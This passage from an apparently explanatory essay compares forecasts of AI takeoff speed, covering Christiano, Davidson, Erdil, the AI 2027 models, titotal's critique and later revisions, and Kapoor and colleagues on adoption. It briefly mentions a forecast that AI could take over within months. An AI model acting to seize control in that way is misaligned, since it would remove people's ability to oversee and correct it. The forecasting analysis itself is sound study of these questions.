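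Christiano also replied to the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution selected our ancestors for survival and reproduction, so their ability to develop technology could jump as a by-product. AI developers deliberately select for usefulness, which makes a jump in usefulness less likely.

Christiano's "Takeoff Speeds" states that AI's usefulness will rise without a large jump. Its definition of a slow takeoff implies self-reinforcing growth, because world output must double over four years before it first doubles in one. Christiano and Yudkowsky both expect acceleration but disagree about whether weaker AI will have large effects before stronger AI arrives.

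The history of technology mostly supports Christiano, since AI Impacts found few large jumps even in trends it chose because they seemed likely to contain some. But the record speed for crossing the Atlantic jumped once aircraft could fly that far, and AI research could have a similar threshold if AI has limited use until it can do a whole project unaided.

In 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a forecast they disagreed on. Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025. Someone who trusted both forecasters equally beforehand should now favour Yudkowsky by about two to one. This is modest evidence, and it is more about how fast AI improves at mathematics than about whether progress comes in jumps.

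Christiano now expects events to move very quickly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months. This is compatible with the premise that weaker systems come first, since AI had already begun to speed up research. But world output could not complete a four-year doubling in that time, so a takeover that led straight into explosive growth would count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's definition.

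### Davidson's input trends

Tom Davidson's report *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) assumes that effective compute determines how many tasks AI can do. Spending grows, and chips and algorithms improve, on their own trends until AI automates enough work to speed them up. The model combines slope persistence early on with self-reinforcing growth later, and Davidson states both assumptions.

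Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every cognitive task would need about 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His central estimate for the time between those points was about three years, which would require effective compute to grow about 21.5-fold a year on average.

Recent input trends come close to producing a three-year takeoff without any feedback from AI. If training compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 2.7-fold, effective compute grows 13.5-fold a year and crosses the gap in 3.5 years. If training compute grows only 2.5-fold a year, as it would once training runs stop getting longer and stop using a larger share of the world's chips, crossing the gap takes 4.8 years. A three-year takeoff therefore requires much more help from AI if the input trends slow first.

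Computing power and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected. With newer data, his model puts human-level AI in the late 2020s or early 2030s, instead of around 2040. He has also built a simpler model, which by November 2026 predicted superintelligence in about a year, according to Lifland and colleagues. That prediction applies only if better software can sustain the feedback without more chips.

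### Erdil's slowing revenue

In April 2025, Erdil argued that revenue was a better guide to automation than impressive test results. He estimated that jobs that could be done remotely paid about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and asked when the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue would reach that level. With steady exponential growth, it would take seven or eight years. But Nvidia's revenue had been growing by a roughly constant dollar amount since early 2023, and if that trend continued, it would take centuries.

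Erdil chose a path between the two, on which the growth rate falls by about 30% with each doubling. For example, suppose revenue must double seven more times and the first doubling takes a year.

| Fall in the growth rate with each doubling | Time for seven doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 7 years |
| 30% | 26 years |
| 50%, which is roughly linear growth | 127 years |

The 30% figure is Erdil's judgement, which he supports with the slowdown in internet revenue after 2000. He argues, though, that any substantial slowdown would put full automation of remote work decades away.

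Erdil expects only some trends to slow down. In a separate calculation, he assumes that the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate for 20 years. With $10 trillion of spending a year, data centres would then have about ten times the computing power he attributes to all human brains. He also expects explosive economic growth after AI has automated much of the economy, because the supply of chips, data and labour could then expand together. His argument for long timelines therefore combines a slowing trend, a persistent one and later acceleration, and he states all three.

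He gave a 30% chance that remote work would be fully automated within ten years. He also gave a 10% chance that, in the next decade, algorithmic progress would run ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of computing power no more than doubled. His main reasons for doubt were that research needs experiments and that many software improvements work only at large scale. Gundlach and colleagues later found evidence for the second point.

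Revenue growth hasn't slowed as early as one might expect from Erdil's argument. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, nine months after its release. But one product at a fast-growing company is weak evidence about the whole industry, and a forecast about the next 20 years could still be right after two years of strong growth.

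### The shortening doublings in *AI 2027*

The scenario *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI automating its own research and becoming superintelligent within a few years. The supporting forecast by Lifland and Jurkovic concerned an earlier milestone, the superhuman coder. With 5% of its computing power, a company could run 30 such systems for every human research engineer it employs, each working 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

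The simpler of their two methods started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which could complete 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. They set the first doubling time for this time horizon at 4.5 months, after weighing seven months for METR's trend since 2019, 3.5 months for the trend since 2024 and 2.5 months for another coding benchmark. They gave nearly even odds that each doubling would be 10% shorter than the last. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a horizon of about 1.5 months, and Lifland thought ten years.

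In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, the physicist who writes as titotal objected to nearly every step of those models. Titotal argued that if the recent fast stretch was temporary, the forecast should start from the long-run doubling time. Forecasters could reasonably assume that the faster pace will continue, but they should state that assumption.

Even the version that Lifland and Jurkovic called exponential did not follow a constant trend, because they separately assumed that AI would speed up AI research. When titotal ran that part of the model backwards, it implied that progress in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022. But Jurkovic estimated that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by only 3 to 30%.

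titotal drew six curves that could each arguably fit the data, without endorsing any of them, to show how much depended on the choice.

| Assumption | Horizon reaches 1.5 months | Horizon reaches ten years |
|---|---|---|
| METR's long-run doubling time | 2031 | 2035 |
| Doublings gradually speed up | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| The 2024–2025 pace is the new normal | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time, and AI speeds up research | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
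| Each doubling takes 20% less time | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| An S-curve levels off at ten hours | Never | Never |

Lifland's threshold is about 80 times Jurkovic's. Using Lifland's instead delays the forecast date by four years on METR's long-run trend but by only about six months on the curve from *AI 2027*. When each doubling is shorter than the last, as on that curve, the threshold hardly affects the date, so the forecast depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

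The two steepest curves have greatly overestimated progress on METR's tasks. They predicted a horizon of about 250 working hours at 80% reliability by mid-2026, but in November METR estimated that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours at only 50% reliability. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that 50% horizons are about 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check. At METR's old doubling time, horizons would take 30 months to grow by a factor of 20, so the choice of tasks can matter as much as the choice of curve.

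Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted several of titotal's corrections and awarded a $500 bounty, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. Lifland's revised model, which allowed for uncertainty in the 10% figure, had a median date of 2029, two years later than before.

### Later dates, then earlier ones

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced these methods with the AI Futures Model, which tracks coding separately from research taste, the ability to choose promising directions and learn from experiments. The new model put full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one did. About two years of the difference came from assuming that AI would speed up research less before it could do all the coding. The old model had assumed that doubling research effort would permanently double software progress, which means setting *β* to zero in the research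 equation.

In the new model, a takeoff might or might not sustain itself. In the median case, if only research taste improved after full automation, each doubling of AI's contribution to research would take 20% longer than the last. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations. In the others, a growing supply of chips could still keep progress fast.

Kokotajlo, who had been among the most confident that a takeoff was near, also leaned towards slope reversion at the time. His reason, which *METR Time Horizons* later gave too, was that reinforcement learning would run out of room to expand. He thought the slowdown might already be starting.

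By April 2026, newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland had shortened his to 4.5. Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

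A simplified calculation shows why the slope mattered so much. Going from a one-hour horizon to one working year, or 2,000 hours, takes 11 doublings, which would take 60 months at the old estimate and 44 at Kokotajlo's new one. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, which shortens the timeline by about another six months.

In August the project began to rely more on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo estimated it at 2 and thought the amount above 1 was doubling every five months. An automated coder would need an uplift of about 20, which would arrive in 21 months, in spring 2028, if this simple trend held. The project judged that events were moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*.

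The project revised its forecasts again in November because it inferred from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive. Lifland and colleagues concluded that reality was five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

That doesn't show that the original curve was right, because the new forecast relies on AI helping with research, while the original curve's doubling times shortened independently of any such help.

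### A superhuman researcher with and without feedback

The November update focused on the superhuman AI researcher, an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Lifland and colleagues expect one in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65% chance that AI will match or beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

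Their simplest relevant calculation extends recent progress in research taste in a straight line and gives July or September 2027, depending on whether it allows for uncertainty in its parameters. Their second calculation keeps only the simulations from the AI Futures Model in which AI sped up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026, and gives a median of February 2027.

Feedback accounts for only part of that five-to-seven-month gap. Most of the filtered simulations also start with better research taste, which in the median case already equals a typical human researcher's. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

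They did not publish a version with slope reversion, but their figures allow a rough estimate. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's index scores rose about 15 points a year before October 2025 and 29 points a year afterwards. At 29 points a year, scores would rise 19 to 24 points in the eight to ten months to July or September 2027. If the rate returned at once to 15 points a year, the same rise would take 15 to 19 months. The last three rows of the table assume that research taste improves in step with the index and that Anthropic keeps all its gains so far.

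| Progress after November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's contribution grows further (filtered model) | February 2027 |
| The recent pace continues | July or September 2027 |
| The extra pace halves every 12 months | August to October 2027 |
| The pace returns at once to that of 2024–2025 | February to June 2028 |
| The pace returns at once to half that of 2024–2025 | Mid-2029 to early 2030 |

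Gradual reversion barely changes the date because the milestone is too close for the extra growth to fade much. The choice of old rate matters more. The period from March 2024 to October 2025 was itself fast, and the last row shows roughly what would happen if progress fell back to its pace before reasoning models.

These dates mark the start of a takeoff driven by fully automated research. Its speed afterwards depends much more on feedback. If the feedback is weak, a superhuman researcher in early 2027 could still lead to a slow takeoff.

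Filtering the model this way also assumes that METR's estimate is accurate. If fast simulations made up 4% of the total, METR's finding would need to be 24 times as likely in a fast simulation as in a slow one to make the two groups equally likely. Such a surprising finding can also mean that the model is wrong. Lifland and colleagues looked for a mistake but reached no firm conclusion, so the fast simulations may match November's figure for the wrong reasons.

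*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that estimates of how much AI speeds up progress attribute too much to AI. Anthropic would probably give more productive researchers more computing power for experiments. If that computing power had reached twice its expected level, progress would be about 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. OpenAI researchers were asked how much computing power or staff they would give up to keep the newest models, and their answers imply a further speed-up of only 1.10 to 1.12 times. Multiplied together, these factors give about 1.4, well below METR's main estimate of 1.9 but close to its estimate when it included other developers.

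The cause affects what happens next because AI's contribution could keep growing as AI improves, whereas extra computing power for experiments depends on budgets and chip supply. Tadepalli also doubts that a superhuman AI researcher would lead quickly to AI that is superhuman at everything, because other fields may require data that AI research can't supply. METR's assessment doesn't address that step. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028.

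### Institutions that set the pace

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that people and organisations, more than capabilities, will determine how fast AI changes society, because firms must reorganise work, regulators must adapt, and people must learn what they can trust AI to do. They still expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, and they take the automation of AI research seriously.

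They argue that rapid progress in capability will persist, and imply that adoption will stay closer to its historical pace. That would be a slow takeoff by an economic measure, even if AI's test scores rose very quickly.

Electricity is the standard precedent for slow adoption. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899, according to the economic historian Paul David. By 1920, electric motors supplied about half. Factories gained most when they replaced a central steam engine with many small motors and rearranged their machines, which often meant waiting for a new building.

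AI can spread faster than electricity did because many customers need only an internet connection, as Claude Code's early revenue suggests. AI companies can also use their own models in research without waiting for other organisations to change. The electricity comparison is therefore stronger evidence about hospitals and factories than about AI laboratories. Kapoor and his co-authors do not assume that automated research will end in superintelligence, partly because they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended tasks. If that gap closed, institutions could still delay AI's economic effects without delaying the development of dangerous abilities.

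### Comparing the arguments

Arguments for both fast and slow takeoff assume that some trends will persist and others won't. Yudkowsky's early calculation produces explosive progress in calendar time only if each doubling continues to take the same amount of work. Kokotajlo expected the gains from reinforcement learning to fade but still thought a fast takeoff would follow once AI could automate research. On the slower side, Erdil assumes that computing prices will keep falling for two decades but expects revenue growth to decline, and Kapoor and his co-authors assume rapid progress in capability but slow institutional change.

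| Argument | Quantity | Assumed process | Reference period | Evidence for | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | AI's ability to improve itself | Self-reinforcing growth above a threshold | None, because old rates stop applying | Central estimates of the return to AI research are above 1 | Most ranges extend below 1, and experiments may limit research |
| Christiano (2018) | AI's usefulness and world output | Acceleration without a large jump | History of technology | Large jumps are uncommon | Some technologies jumped on reaching a threshold |
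| Davidson (2023) | Effective compute | Slope persistence, then feedback from automation | Input trends before automation | Inputs grew faster than expected | Run length and spending cannot keep growing at recent rates |
| Erdil | AI revenue | Falling growth rate, with acceleration after broad automation | Internet boom and Nvidia's revenue since 2023 | Internet revenue growth slowed tenfold | AI spending was still growing rapidly in 2026 |
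| Lifland and colleagues | AI's research ability | Slope persistence or self-reinforcing growth | Progress at Anthropic since October 2025 | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Public time horizons show no second speed-up |
| Kapoor and co-authors | AI's effects on society | Fast progress in capability, with adoption near its historical pace | Earlier general-purpose technologies | Factories took decades to electrify | AI coding tools spread quickly |

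A reader can test any forecast of a return to normal by asking which quantity is expected to revert. For example, a forecaster who infers a slower takeoff from slower growth in spending must also show that better algorithms won't compensate.

An argument that assumes mean reversion should also specify which average the quantity returns to. If Anthropic's index returns to its 2024–2025 pace, the projected date for a superhuman researcher is in the first half of 2028, and returning to half that pace delays it by well over a year. Someone who expects a fast trend to continue should also say when the trend began, because a rate measured over one year at one company may not apply to the whole field.

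The last check is whether evidence supports the mechanism behind a forecast. Kokotajlo expected a slowdown because he thought reinforcement learning would run out of room to expand, which companies' use of computing power could confirm or refute. A forecast of self-reinforcing growth needs the same kind of test. If AI's contribution is compounding, research teams should keep getting faster even when their budgets for experiments grow no faster than before.
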